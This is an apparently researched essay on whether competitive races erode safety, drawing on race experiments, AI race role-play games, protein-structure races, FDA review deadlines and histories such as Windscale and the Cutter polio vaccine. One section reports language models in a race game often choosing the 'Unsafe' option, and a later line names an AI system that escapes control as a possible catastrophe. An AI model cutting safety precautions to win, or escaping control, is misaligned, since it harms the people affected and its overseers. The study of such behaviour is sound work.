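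In a different patent game, Kassab and Xie (2025) found behaviour closer to theory (*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*). Players who were level made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least. This seems to conflict with the idea that laggards rush, but the two games create different incentives for speed. Effort in the patent game costs money straight away, so a follower with little hope saves money by giving up. In the 2026 race, the faster move earns more in every round and only winners risk a setback, so a follower with little hope does best by playing Unsafe. A real laggard faces some of both incentives, because computing power costs money straight away while skipping a test saves it.

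Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues that did vary the strength of competition. Stronger competition raised research spending by firms that were level with their rivals and lowered it among those that were behind. This is better evidence on cause than the 2026 race, but it concerns speed, not precautions. Kassab and Xie describe another experiment, by Silipo, in which players could cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they neared the finish. Fudenberg and Koh's theory similarly suggests that late in a race, firms may refuse a deal they would have accepted early.

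### Language models in the same game

For *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same race in August 2026. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played in pairs, and two of the OpenAI models also played in groups of three to five. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for humans.

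GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but played differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict human choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the program's predictive weight, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, whereas people's choices hardly changed with the risk level.

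To interpret these choices, we need to know whether a model can follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always looked up the income from a single round correctly. But it worked out the current state of the race in only 37 percent of cases, updated that state correctly after a move in 22 percent and calculated expected earnings correctly in 17 percent. The seven stronger models may do much better, but nobody has given them the same test, so it is unclear how far their moves reflect an understanding of the race.

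The wording of the prompt also strongly affected how the models played. Pham and colleagues gave five of the seven models a description of their company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. In people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to play. A model's choices in this game may therefore depend more on the prompt than on any stable attitude to risk.

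The results from larger groups do not establish whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, as they usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. Adding players also changed the income from each round and the length of the prompt, and each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races.

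Pham and colleagues rightly do not treat the models as substitutes for human participants. Repeated runs of one model tend to be similar, while people given the same instructions vary widely. GPT-5-nano, for example, followed one cautious pattern in 99 percent of its games, a pattern that 39 percent of people followed. The models are even less like companies, where many people may spend months on such a decision. The results are more relevant to AI agents that may one day make such decisions, although a different prompt could change how those agents behave.

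### Governments and companies around a table

Role-playing games allow a wider range of choices but less experimental control. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent, while AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced an early version as a way to explore plausible futures, find critical decisions and educate people. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among projects. It can keep its plans secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

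*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be especially concerned about AI risk. The other 38, which usually had 8 to 12 players, were for existing groups, including university classes, think tanks and, in four cases, AI companies. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

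Companies that aimed for the most advanced AI usually left safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Governments tended to react to problems after they appeared. Negotiations late in the game rarely produced a deal that satisfied both the American and Chinese governments. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but at least one team usually broke it in secret.

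In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, for example by hacking its research. A visible lead can provoke sabotage, and a leader that expects an attack has another reason to hurry. In most race models, the side that is behind can change only its speed or its precautions, so these models don't cover sabotage.

When all research was public, the facilitators also saw companies race almost every time, whereas full publication ends the contest in Gan's model. This may be because teams in the game could still gain an advantage by hiring researchers or building research capacity. Real companies could do the same, so publishing findings would probably slow them less than it does in Gan's model.

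These reports are more useful for suggesting what could happen than for showing how often it does. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also shared lessons with one another, so their recollections are not independent. The paper uses phrases such as "quite a few" instead of counts.

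The rules also produced some of the patterns. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the racing in the game is little evidence that real companies would race. After an agreement, the facilitator may ask each team in private whether it will comply or defect, which prompts every team to consider cheating. A team that cheats on the last turn also can't be punished later.

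Players' behaviour is more informative where the rules left it open. Players representing China and a Chinese company often planned their turns together without being told to, while players representing American companies more often acted without their government's knowledge. Even this behaviour mainly shows what the players believed about the two countries, and none of the in-person games took place in China.

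### What the laboratory leaves out

In the online race, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an accident with a real technology can kill people who had no part in the race. If setbacks in the experiment also hurt other people, players could become more or less careful. Many people would take more care if a stranger might suffer, but a player who bears only a small part of the damage has less reason to be careful than one who could lose everything. Researchers could test this by cutting a third participant's pay when a player has a setback.

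Participants also decide alone and within minutes, without colleagues who could talk them into or out of a risk. Intelligence Rising is a little more realistic because teammates have to agree on a plan, but they don't have to satisfy investors or worry about losing their jobs.

The online game also leaves out law and reputation. Its players were anonymous strangers who met for one race. A company that cuts precautions can face lawsuits and regulators and lose customers, sometimes years later. Companies are therefore probably less willing than the players were to risk a failure for which others could hold them responsible.

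## Statistical studies of deadlines, scientific races and early entrants

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests whether scientists do worse work when they fear that someone else will publish first. It uses the unusually detailed records left by structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists compete for months with jobs and grants at stake, whereas players in the online race risked a few pounds over a few minutes.

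### Races to solve protein structures

To determine a protein's structure, a team usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Since about 1999, most journals have required teams to deposit their models in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures deposited between 1993 and 2018, each the first for its protein.

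Hill and Stein needed to know which proteins would attract rivals, so they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure. They used only facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains about 18 percent of the variation in citations. They call a protein's predicted rank its potential.

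The archive also shows how fast and how well each team worked. Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the model, which leaves out the months a team may spend growing crystals. Their quality index combines the level of detail in the X-ray data, the model's fit to data the team set aside for checking, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. It measures how well the team did the work, not how important the protein is.

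Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were over 60 percent more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race in which two teams had finished models at the same time. Teams also completed models of the high-potential proteins about two and a half months faster, and those models were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Most of the gap in quality remains when Hill and Stein compare different projects by the same lead scientist, which suggests that it is not mainly due to careless scientists choosing famous proteins.

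Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Larger proteins do have worse models, but adjusting for size reduces the gap by only about a tenth. Difficulty can take other forms, so Hill and Stein turned to structural genomics groups, which worked on similar proteins with less reason to hurry. These publicly funded teams were assigned to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories.

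The table shows how speed and quality change from low-potential to high-potential proteins, using Hill and Stein's estimates.

| Teams | Time from X-ray data to deposit | Quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| University and company laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 lower |
| Structural genomics groups | 1.8 months longer | 0.26 lower |
| Difference between them | 4.3 months | 0.39 |

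If important proteins are harder for everyone, the decline in the structural genomics groups measures that difficulty, and competition accounts for the remaining 0.39. The effect of competition may be larger if those groups also raced a little. It may be smaller if they gave up on difficult proteins sooner, because their finished structures would then look better for reasons unrelated to competition. Proteins were also not randomly assigned to the two kinds of team.

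### A weaker result from actual races

The simplest comparison gives less support to the claim that racing lowers quality. Structures in an actual race reached the archive about five months sooner than others of similar size, but their quality was practically the same.

Hill and Stein reply that recorded races are a poor measure of the threat scientists felt, and the evidence supports them. Structural biologists in their survey estimated a 57 percent chance of having a rival even on a project headed for a medium-impact journal, yet only about 8 percent of structures from universities and companies were in a recorded race. Hill and Stein therefore compared human proteins, which are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, with proteins from other species. If competition is the only reason the two groups differ, that small increase in racing shortens the work by about two months and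 lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

This reply does not fully explain the result. Random noise in the record of races should weaken the apparent effects on speed and quality in the same proportion. But in the simple comparison, the effect on speed is about a twelfth as large as in the comparison based on human proteins, while the effect on quality almost disappears. One possible reason is that a race is recorded only if two teams succeed, which is more likely with an easy protein, and easy proteins yield better models. Another is that human proteins differ from others in some way besides competition, which would mean that the estimate based on them is too large.

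A survey experiment avoids these problems, though it measures intentions instead of finished work. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. They told some, at random, that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. The first group expected to need 17 months to finish, and the second expected to need 11, about a third less. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, and scored 3.4 percent lower on this measure. The scientists may have been reluctant to admit that they would cut checks, and only about a tenth of those invited completed the survey. Responses from 8,237 researchers in structural biology and other fields showed a similar pattern in most fields.

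### The cost of haste and the value of second place

A rushed protein structure can still show roughly what the protein does, but designing a drug requires more detail. About 35 percent of the structures from universities and companies fall short of a common standard of detail for drug design. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to competition, usually by repeating the experiment from the start. On average, the best version appeared four years after the first.

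Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure greatly overstates the damage from racing because it includes every repeat deposit, and most of those brought no improvement in quality. Even the lower figure is based on the assumption that scientists would not have repeated the work if the first team had taken more time.

Scientists rush even though finishing second still brings substantial rewards. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) finds that a team that loses a race is less likely to publish in a top journal and receives 21 percent fewer citations. Some journals have promised to treat such papers as if they were first, the kind of remedy that Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests.

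Early structural biologists had another remedy for haste. Several teams could attempt the uncertain first step of crystallising a protein, but once one announced success, the others usually left it to finish. This removed the pressure at the stage when more time reliably improves the result. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists became secretive about their projects. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold2 (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). The estimates of haste therefore concern an earlier kind of competition.

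### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Time pressure can also come from a deadline instead of a rival. A 1992 American law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new drugs. In return, the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. It had six months for priority drugs and 12 for standard ones, and a later law cut the standard deadline to 10 months. According to KFF Health News's *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

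Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved near the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. FDA staff replied in a letter to the journal that the data contained errors and did not support the conclusion.

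Carpenter repeated the work with other colleagues and more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). They first tested whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the new system, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance of approval had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. No such peak existed before the law. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline moved, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

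They then examined what happened to 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, adjusting for the disease, the company's experience, the number of existing treatments, priority status and the year the company applied.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved near a deadline, compared with others | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
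| Company discontinues a dosage form | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges, which follow from the published standard errors, are very wide because serious safety problems are rare. The true effect on withdrawals could be modest or enormous, and a few misclassified drugs could change the estimate substantially, so the quality of the data is especially important. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli report several clear errors in the 2012 data and say that the analysis omitted obvious differences between drugs. After correcting the errors and adjusting for those differences, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time pressure and later safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had previously defended the agency by signing the FDA letter, but whether the data contain errors does not depend on their motives.

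The effect of haste would be difficult to isolate even with perfect data. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and still be debating doubtful ones when the deadline arrives, in which case the doubtful drugs would have more problems however carefully the reviewers worked. Drugs approved after the deadline would make a useful comparison, since they were presumably at least as difficult to review but the pressure had passed. However, Carpenter and colleagues' main estimates combine these drugs with those approved early. They also made a separate comparison with drugs that reached the same stage of review before the law existed, and report that it supports their result, but there were fewer review staff in those years.

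There is at least a plausible way for haste to cause harm. Reviewers write drug labels, which include warnings and instructions for safe use, near the end of the review. In a 2003 report by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about rushing this work. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted outside advisers less often after it began to work under deadlines. Their evidence that it consulted them less often for drugs approved near a deadline is weaker, because only one of two statistical models found a significant difference.

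The deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs, but it is still unclear whether they made those drugs less safe. Even if they did, the law was not necessarily a mistake, because faster reviews let patients start effective treatments sooner and the fees paid for more reviewers. If the harm comes from rushing in the last weeks before a deadline, the FDA could start work on labels earlier or allow short extensions without returning to reviews that take almost three years.

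### Whether the first company keeps its lead

People are most tempted to rush when they expect the first to arrive to stay ahead. In the 1980s, marketing researchers had good reason to think that pioneers usually did. Studies based on a large database of American businesses found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets on average, well ahead of later entrants. But the database included only surviving businesses and relied on companies' own reports of whether they had been pioneers. It therefore left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt and could count successful latecomers as pioneers.

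In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used historical sources to identify the pioneer in each of 50 product categories, which they defined as the first company to sell a product in the category. Their study covered about 500 brands. They compared pioneers with early leaders, the companies with the largest market share while the category was beginning to grow. The early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

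| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market when studied | 11% | 53% |

Omitting failed pioneers from a database can inflate the average market share of pioneers. Suppose ten pioneers enter ten markets, five fail and the other five hold 30 percent each. The average share is 30 percent if the database includes only the survivors, but 15 percent if it includes all ten.

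The comparison favors early leaders because a company counts as one only after it has won customers, while a pioneer is counted from its first day of business. Early leaders were therefore bound to do better, and their record does not prove that waiting is a good strategy. Many companies that waited never became leaders. The results also depend on how broadly a category is defined, since the pioneer may be the maker of a crude early product or of the first version that worked well.

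Later researchers avoided part of this problem by comparing pioneers with other early entrants, including firms that had failed. In *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?*, Robinson and Min (2002) compared 167 pioneers in industrial goods with 267 early followers and found that the pioneers were more likely to survive. In *Market Pioneer and Early Follower Survival Risks*, Min, Kalwani and Robinson (2006) found that the pioneer of a new industrial market was often the first to fail if the product was really new, but was less likely to fail than its followers if the product was an incremental improvement.

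This difference is plausible because the first seller of a really new product has to discover what customers want and which design works, and its rivals can learn from its mistakes. An incremental improvement involves less uncertainty, so the first seller can make better use of its head start. Being first with a radically new technology therefore does not reliably lead to long-term leadership, but Golder and Tellis's figures suggest that a company which leads once the market starts to grow has a good chance of keeping its lead.

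### How often progress jumps

If progress comes in large jumps, a follower can suddenly overtake the leader or lose hope of catching up. The research group AI Impacts examined 37 historical trends for such jumps, including the height of structures, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It measured each advance by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. For example, if the longest bridge span had been growing by 5 metres a year, a new bridge that added 500 metres would be a jump of 100 years.

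AI Impacts found ten events that clearly produced a jump in at least one trend equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

AI Impacts found large jumps in 10 of 37 trends, but the share among all technologies is probably much lower, because it was looking for jumps and chose many of the trends after people had suggested them as likely examples. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 trends contain a large jump. If researchers find 10 of those 20 and add 27 ordinary trends, 27 percent of their sample has a large jump, although the true share is 2 percent. The survey shows that large jumps happen, but estimating how often would require a random sample of trends.

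The definition also makes large jumps much easier to find in slow fields. A gain of 50 percent equals about 100 years of progress if a technology normally improves by 0.4 percent a year, but only one year if it normally improves by 50 percent. In a technology that doubles in performance every year, a jump of 100 years is practically impossible. Yet an advance of one or two years could change who leads such a field if the main rivals are only months apart, so the rarity of 100-year jumps does not mean that a company or government with a short lead is likely to keep it.

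A jump in a single measure can also be larger than the practical improvement. A new superconductor may set a temperature record but be too brittle or expensive for most uses. AI Impacts did not record whether the developer behind each jump kept its lead, so the survey is more useful for judging how suddenly a technology can advance than for predicting who will control it.

### When failure harms everyone

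All four datasets come from settings where the world can recover from a failure. That affects how well they apply to a technology that could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes control.

The evidence from structural biology applies best to the decision to stop checking and publish. Trained scientists who knew the value of more work probably did less of it because they feared a rival would publish first. The effect could be smaller or larger among developers of a dangerous technology. A scientist who publishes a poor structure loses little, and another team can redo it for about $120,000. Developers who could die in their own disaster have more reason to be careful, though they would still suffer only a small part of the total harm. Quality is also easier to judge in a protein structure than in a precaution against a rare accident, so a hurried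 developer may find the precaution easier to cut.

The drug studies are most relevant to rules that require an outside reviewer to approve a dangerous technology. A strict deadline can change when a reviewer approves something, even without competition. The FDA can withdraw a drug after it harms some patients, but a reviewer would have no such second chance with a technology whose first serious failure could be catastrophic. For such a technology, even a small and uncertain effect of deadlines would be a reason to let reviewers extend them.

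The research on pioneers applies least well. Latecomers overtook pioneers because the markets stayed open and they had time to learn from others' mistakes. Latecomers won't have that opportunity if the first developer causes a global disaster or uses its lead to stop others from competing. For technologies where the first developer could do neither, the failure rate of pioneers is a good reason to doubt that arriving a few months earlier is worth a large risk.

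## Three histories of safety under time pressure

Official inquiries and historians' accounts sometimes show what people knew when they hurried, which the records of proteins and drugs rarely do. A British reactor fire, an American polio vaccine and the Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 all involved great haste, but people gave up different things in each case to save time.

### Windscale

British scientists worked on the wartime atomic bomb, but in 1946 an American law ended technical cooperation. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who led the work, thought that building one was a test any first-class power had to pass. The bomb needed plutonium, so engineers built two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale on the coast of northwest England. The first started up in October 1950, and Britain exploded its first bomb two years later.

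In each pile, uranium fuel lay in channels through a huge block of graphite, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. The American plutonium reactors used water for cooling. If the water stopped flowing, the reaction could speed up and melt the core, so the Americans built these reactors far from towns. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The story of the Windscale Piles*, Britain did not have enough empty land to do the same, so it cooled its piles with air.

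In an essay from Keele University, Russell argues that government deadlines led the builders to put results ahead of safety. Air cooling is a poor example of this because, besides being quicker and about 40 percent cheaper to build, it removed the danger that worried the engineers most. But it also sent air from the core directly up a chimney and out over the countryside. A sealed reactor cooled by pressurised gas would have been safer still, but the government rejected a proposal to build one as the second pile.

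The designers almost left out the exhaust filters. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research laboratory, calculated how a fire would spread contaminated air. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the chairman of the design committee replied that two tons of air went up the chimney every second and said, "Can't filter that." Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, then visited the United States and came back convinced that the piles needed filters. Builders had already put up the first 70 feet of one chimney, so they had to hoist 200 tons of steel to the top.

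Engineers mocked the filters as "Cockcroft's Follies", and Cockcroft had misread the evidence. The alarm began with uranium particles found near an American reactor, but the particles came from a chemical plant next to it. Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of construction, later proposed removing the filters because they cost about £3,000 a week in extra power for the blowers. The managers at Windscale refused.

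Graphite caused the more serious problem. Neutrons knock its carbon atoms out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can later escape as a burst of heat. British scientists knew about this effect, which the physicist Eugene Wigner had discovered during the war. In 1948 Edward Teller, an American physicist, warned them that a release might set fuel on fire. They thought the risk was small compared with the dangers of water cooling.

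In 1952 both piles heated up unexpectedly while they were shut down. Closing them for good would have delayed the weapons programme by up to four years. The operators instead began to heat the graphite periodically to release its stored energy gradually, a procedure called annealing. It was never routine. The core had 3,440 fuel channels, and when a manager asked for enough temperature sensors to cover it, engineers could supply only 66 for the graphite and 20 for the uranium. The operators also doubled the amount of running between anneals, which reduced stoppages but let more energy build up before each anneal.

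In March 1955 Winston Churchill publicly committed Britain to building a hydrogen bomb, which increased the demands on the piles. The prospect of a ban on nuclear tests soon tightened the schedule. There was no time to build a new reactor to make tritium, one of the bomb's ingredients, so the operators made it in the piles by inserting cartridges of lithium and magnesium. Engineers switched to larger rods to increase output. By December 1956 each rod had a single aluminium casing, whereas an earlier version had two.

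On 7 October 1957 the operators began to anneal Pile No. 1. The next morning most sensors showed falling temperatures, and the physicist on duty heated the core a second time. In 1954 and 1955 the operators had waited at least 24 hours, until every sensor showed cooling, before heating the core again. On 10 October workers opened a plug and saw glowing metal. Fire had spread to about 120 channels. Carbon dioxide had no effect, and on 11 October the deputy manager, Tom Tuohy, used water, which could have caused an explosion. The water worked once he had also switched off the fans.

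The filters caught some of the radioactive material, but a great deal of iodine escaped. Officials banned local milk, and farmers poured away some three million litres. Estimates based on radiation doses put the eventual toll at about 100 cancer deaths. McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, followed 4,709 people born between 1950 and 1958 in the more contaminated areas. They found five thyroid cancers, compared with about seven expected from the rate in the rest of the county. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of normal to one and a half times normal, so the study cannot rule out a moderate increase.

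### What caused the fire

Penney led the official inquiry, although the piles made plutonium for his own bombs. The inquiry concluded within days that the second heating was too soon and too rapid. The government kept the full report secret until 1988 and publicly blamed poor instruments and staff errors. The historian Lorna Arnold, who later studied the released papers, thought that an accident "had become inevitable" and that the operators had been made scapegoats.

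The 1952 decision is the best evidence that haste mattered. People knew the piles could heat up without warning but kept them running to avoid delaying the weapons programme. The tritium cartridges may also link haste to the fire. Penney's team thought a uranium can probably failed first, but could not rule out one of these lithium-magnesium cartridges. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Arnold considered the precise cause still unclear.

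Ignorance explains more of the design. The engineers had little experience of graphite under neutron bombardment, and when an American visitor gave them better data in 1948, they found that the core they were already building would not work. They redesigned it to allow for the graphite's expansion, but not for controlled heating. The loss of American information made their ignorance worse, since operating data from the air-cooled graphite reactor at Oak Ridge might have helped. But Teller's warning reached Britain, so secrecy can't explain why the scientists gave it so little weight.

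Some failures had little to do with either. David Mosey, who worked on safety in the Canadian nuclear industry, noted that the only formal written guidance for annealing was a memo of fewer than 100 words. Writing proper instructions would have taken a few days. No one had clearly defined who was responsible for safety.

I think haste kept a badly understood machine in use, while ignorance and poor management made it more dangerous than anyone realised. A slower programme would have had time to replace the piles, but it could have had the same fire a few years later if it had kept them. Britain created a nuclear inspectorate after the accident, and the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) credits the fire with inspiring later methods of risk assessment.

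### The Salk vaccine and Cutter Laboratories

On 12 April 1955 researchers at the University of Michigan announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. Parents feared polio, which had no cure and killed or paralysed children every summer. The historical article *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’* recounts that the American government licensed the vaccine within hours. *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* (Offit, 2005) reports that five companies released several million doses the same day. They must have made the doses before they knew the result of the trial.

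Manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde, but some lots from Cutter Laboratories in California still contained live virus. About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine over ten days in mid-April, and roughly 120,000 of the doses were contaminated, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Vaccinated children also infected their families. At least 220,000 people were exposed, of whom 164 were severely paralysed and 10 died. Estimates of milder illness range from 40,000 to 70,000 people. In Idaho, health officials counted 88 polio cases from April to June, compared with the usual 11, and linked 84 of them to the vaccine.

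Cutter's lots had passed the required safety tests, so if officials had waited a month instead of hurrying the licence, but relied on the same tests, they would have released the same lots. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Offit's book on the case, lists several causes, including that manufacturers did not fully understand how to kill the virus. All five companies had trouble with this step, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cutter Laboratories*.

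A dangerous lot can pass a safety test by chance. Suppose a lot of 100 litres contains one live particle per litre, and the tester examines half a litre. The sample will contain no live particle 61 percent of the time, yet the lot holds enough virus to contaminate 100 of its 100,000 doses. Cutter's contamination was far heavier, so bad luck in sampling does not fully explain why its lots passed. Either the tests missed virus that was in the sample, or the samples did not represent what went into the vials.

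More time would have helped if officials had used it to examine how the companies made the vaccine. A congressional hearing in June 1955 mainly blamed the lack of federal scrutiny. Haste may well have contributed to that lax oversight, but oversight can also stay lax for years when there is no deadline.

The speed of the rollout also increased the number of infections. Paralysis appeared 4 to 10 days after vaccination, so most of the 400,000 people had their injections before doctors could recognise the pattern. If officials had released each company's vaccine in a few towns and waited three weeks, they would probably have found the problem after far fewer infections. Some unvaccinated children would have caught polio during the delay, but relatively few, because it would have fallen in spring, before the summer polio season.

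The accident led to the modern American rules for vaccine manufacturing, according to *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines*. It also changed the law on compensation. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay, because the company had implicitly promised a safe product.

### Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

Vaccines normally take about ten years or longer to develop. After laboratory and animal studies, researchers test a vaccine on a small group of people (phase 1), then a larger one (phase 2), and then thousands (phase 3), where they compare it with a placebo. Manufacturers usually wait until after these trials to build large-scale production, because most candidates fail and they don't want to pay for a factory they may not need.

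In 2020 the American government and vaccine companies did many of these things at once. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the federal audit office GAO, companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and began large-scale manufacturing during the trials. The government backed vaccines that worked in different ways, so that they would not all fail for the same scientific reason. It also gave vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies. In December 2020, regulators authorised the first vaccine for emergency use after a phase 3 trial with tens of thousands of participants.

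Starting production early put money at risk. Suppose the government pays for five factories, each making a different vaccine with an independent 40 percent chance of success. On average, three factories make doses that are thrown away, but the chance that at least one vaccine works is 92 percent. A company on its own would rarely accept those odds, but a government losing many lives and a large part of its economy each month could.

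Overlapping the trials put somewhat more risk on volunteers, since some joined a later phase before researchers had all the results of an earlier one. Regulators also made their decision with months of follow-up instead of years. But the programmes still compared each vaccine with a placebo, so regulators could tell whether it worked and whether common side effects were serious.

Money was only one of several conditions that made this possible. Researchers had spent years on the underlying vaccine technologies. The American regulator had said what evidence it expected, so companies could design their trials to provide it. The virus was also spreading quickly, which shortened the trials. Suppose a trial needs 150 infections among 15,000 people who received a placebo. It reaches that number in one month if 1 percent of them catch the disease each month, but takes ten months if 0.1 percent do.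 However much money was available, a trial for a rare disease would have had to be much larger to produce an answer so soon.

### Russia's early approval

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, before phase 3 trials had begun. Mahase (2020) reported in the BMJ article *Covid-19* that the vaccine had apparently been through only a phase 1 trial of 38 people, with no published results. Early trial results later published in *The Lancet* covered 76 people, according to Citeline's *Russia To Roll Out COVID-19 Vaccine Based On Phase II Data*. Officials planned to start phase 3 the day after approval but to offer the vaccine to tens of thousands of people before that trial produced any data, Live Science reported in *Russia approves 'Sputnik V' COVID-19 vaccine with little human testing*.

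Small trials reveal little about side effects. The table gives the chance that a trial would include no cases of a side effect, for different numbers of people vaccinated. The last row uses the number vaccinated in the interim analysis of Sputnik's phase 3 trial.

| People vaccinated | Effect in 1 of 100 people | Effect in 1 of 1,000 | Effect in 1 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 68% | 96% | 99.9% |
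| 76 | 47% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 14,964 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 74% |

A large trial therefore rules out the side effects that would harm many people in a mass campaign but usually misses very rare ones. Only monitoring after approval can find those, and Russia had a weakness there too. *Russia’s Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety* (Callaway, 2020) quotes Svetlana Zavidova, who represents clinical-trial organisations in Russia, as saying that the country's safety-monitoring system was "not the best".

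Interim phase 3 results later put the vaccine's effectiveness at 91.6 percent, with no moderate or severe cases among vaccinated people from three weeks after the first dose, according to The BMJ. This does not make the early approval a good decision, because with the same evidence officials would also have approved a vaccine that failed or caused harm in one person in a hundred. They had some grounds for optimism, since Russian scientists had used similar technology in vaccines against Ebola and Mers. But Chemistry World's *Sputnik V to be approved without large human trial data* pointed out that those vaccines had not been through large phase 3 trials either.

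Russia also gained less time than the dates suggest. It planned mass vaccination for October, but Moscow's campaign began in December, the same month the United States authorised its first vaccine after a large trial. But the early approval left doubts about the vaccine that later results had to overcome.

### Paying for speed or omitting checks

A developer can work faster by spending more, whether on work that may prove useless, on extra staff or on several approaches at once. It can also save time by skipping a check, so that a product reaches users before anyone knows whether it is safe. The American Covid-19 programme saved time mostly by spending more, while Russia sped up its approval by skipping a check.

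The older cases show that the two can occur together. The polio vaccine makers also produced millions of doses before the trial result. The harm came from releasing lots that nobody had checked well enough, not from the early production itself. Windscale's builders also started construction before they understood their graphite. When new data arrived, they had to redesign a core already under construction, and they added the filters at the most awkward point of the chimney.

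Starting early is safe only if the developer is willing to throw away what it has built. A company can destroy a batch of vaccine when a trial fails, especially if a government has already paid for it and other vaccines are in development. Britain could not easily give up the Windscale piles in 1952, because it had no other source of plutonium. Its planners wanted to pursue several routes to the bomb, as the Americans had, but doubted the postwar economy could afford them. Money spent early can become a reason to ignore a bad test result, unless there is also money for an alternative.

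Resources also can't replace every check, because some things can only be learned over time. They helped with Covid-19 because work on a factory can proceed during a trial, and because infections were common enough for the trial to finish quickly. Researchers in 1950 could not have learned within a few months how graphite would behave after years in a reactor, whatever their budget, although more small experiments might have given them an earlier warning.

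### Why the cases cannot give a rate

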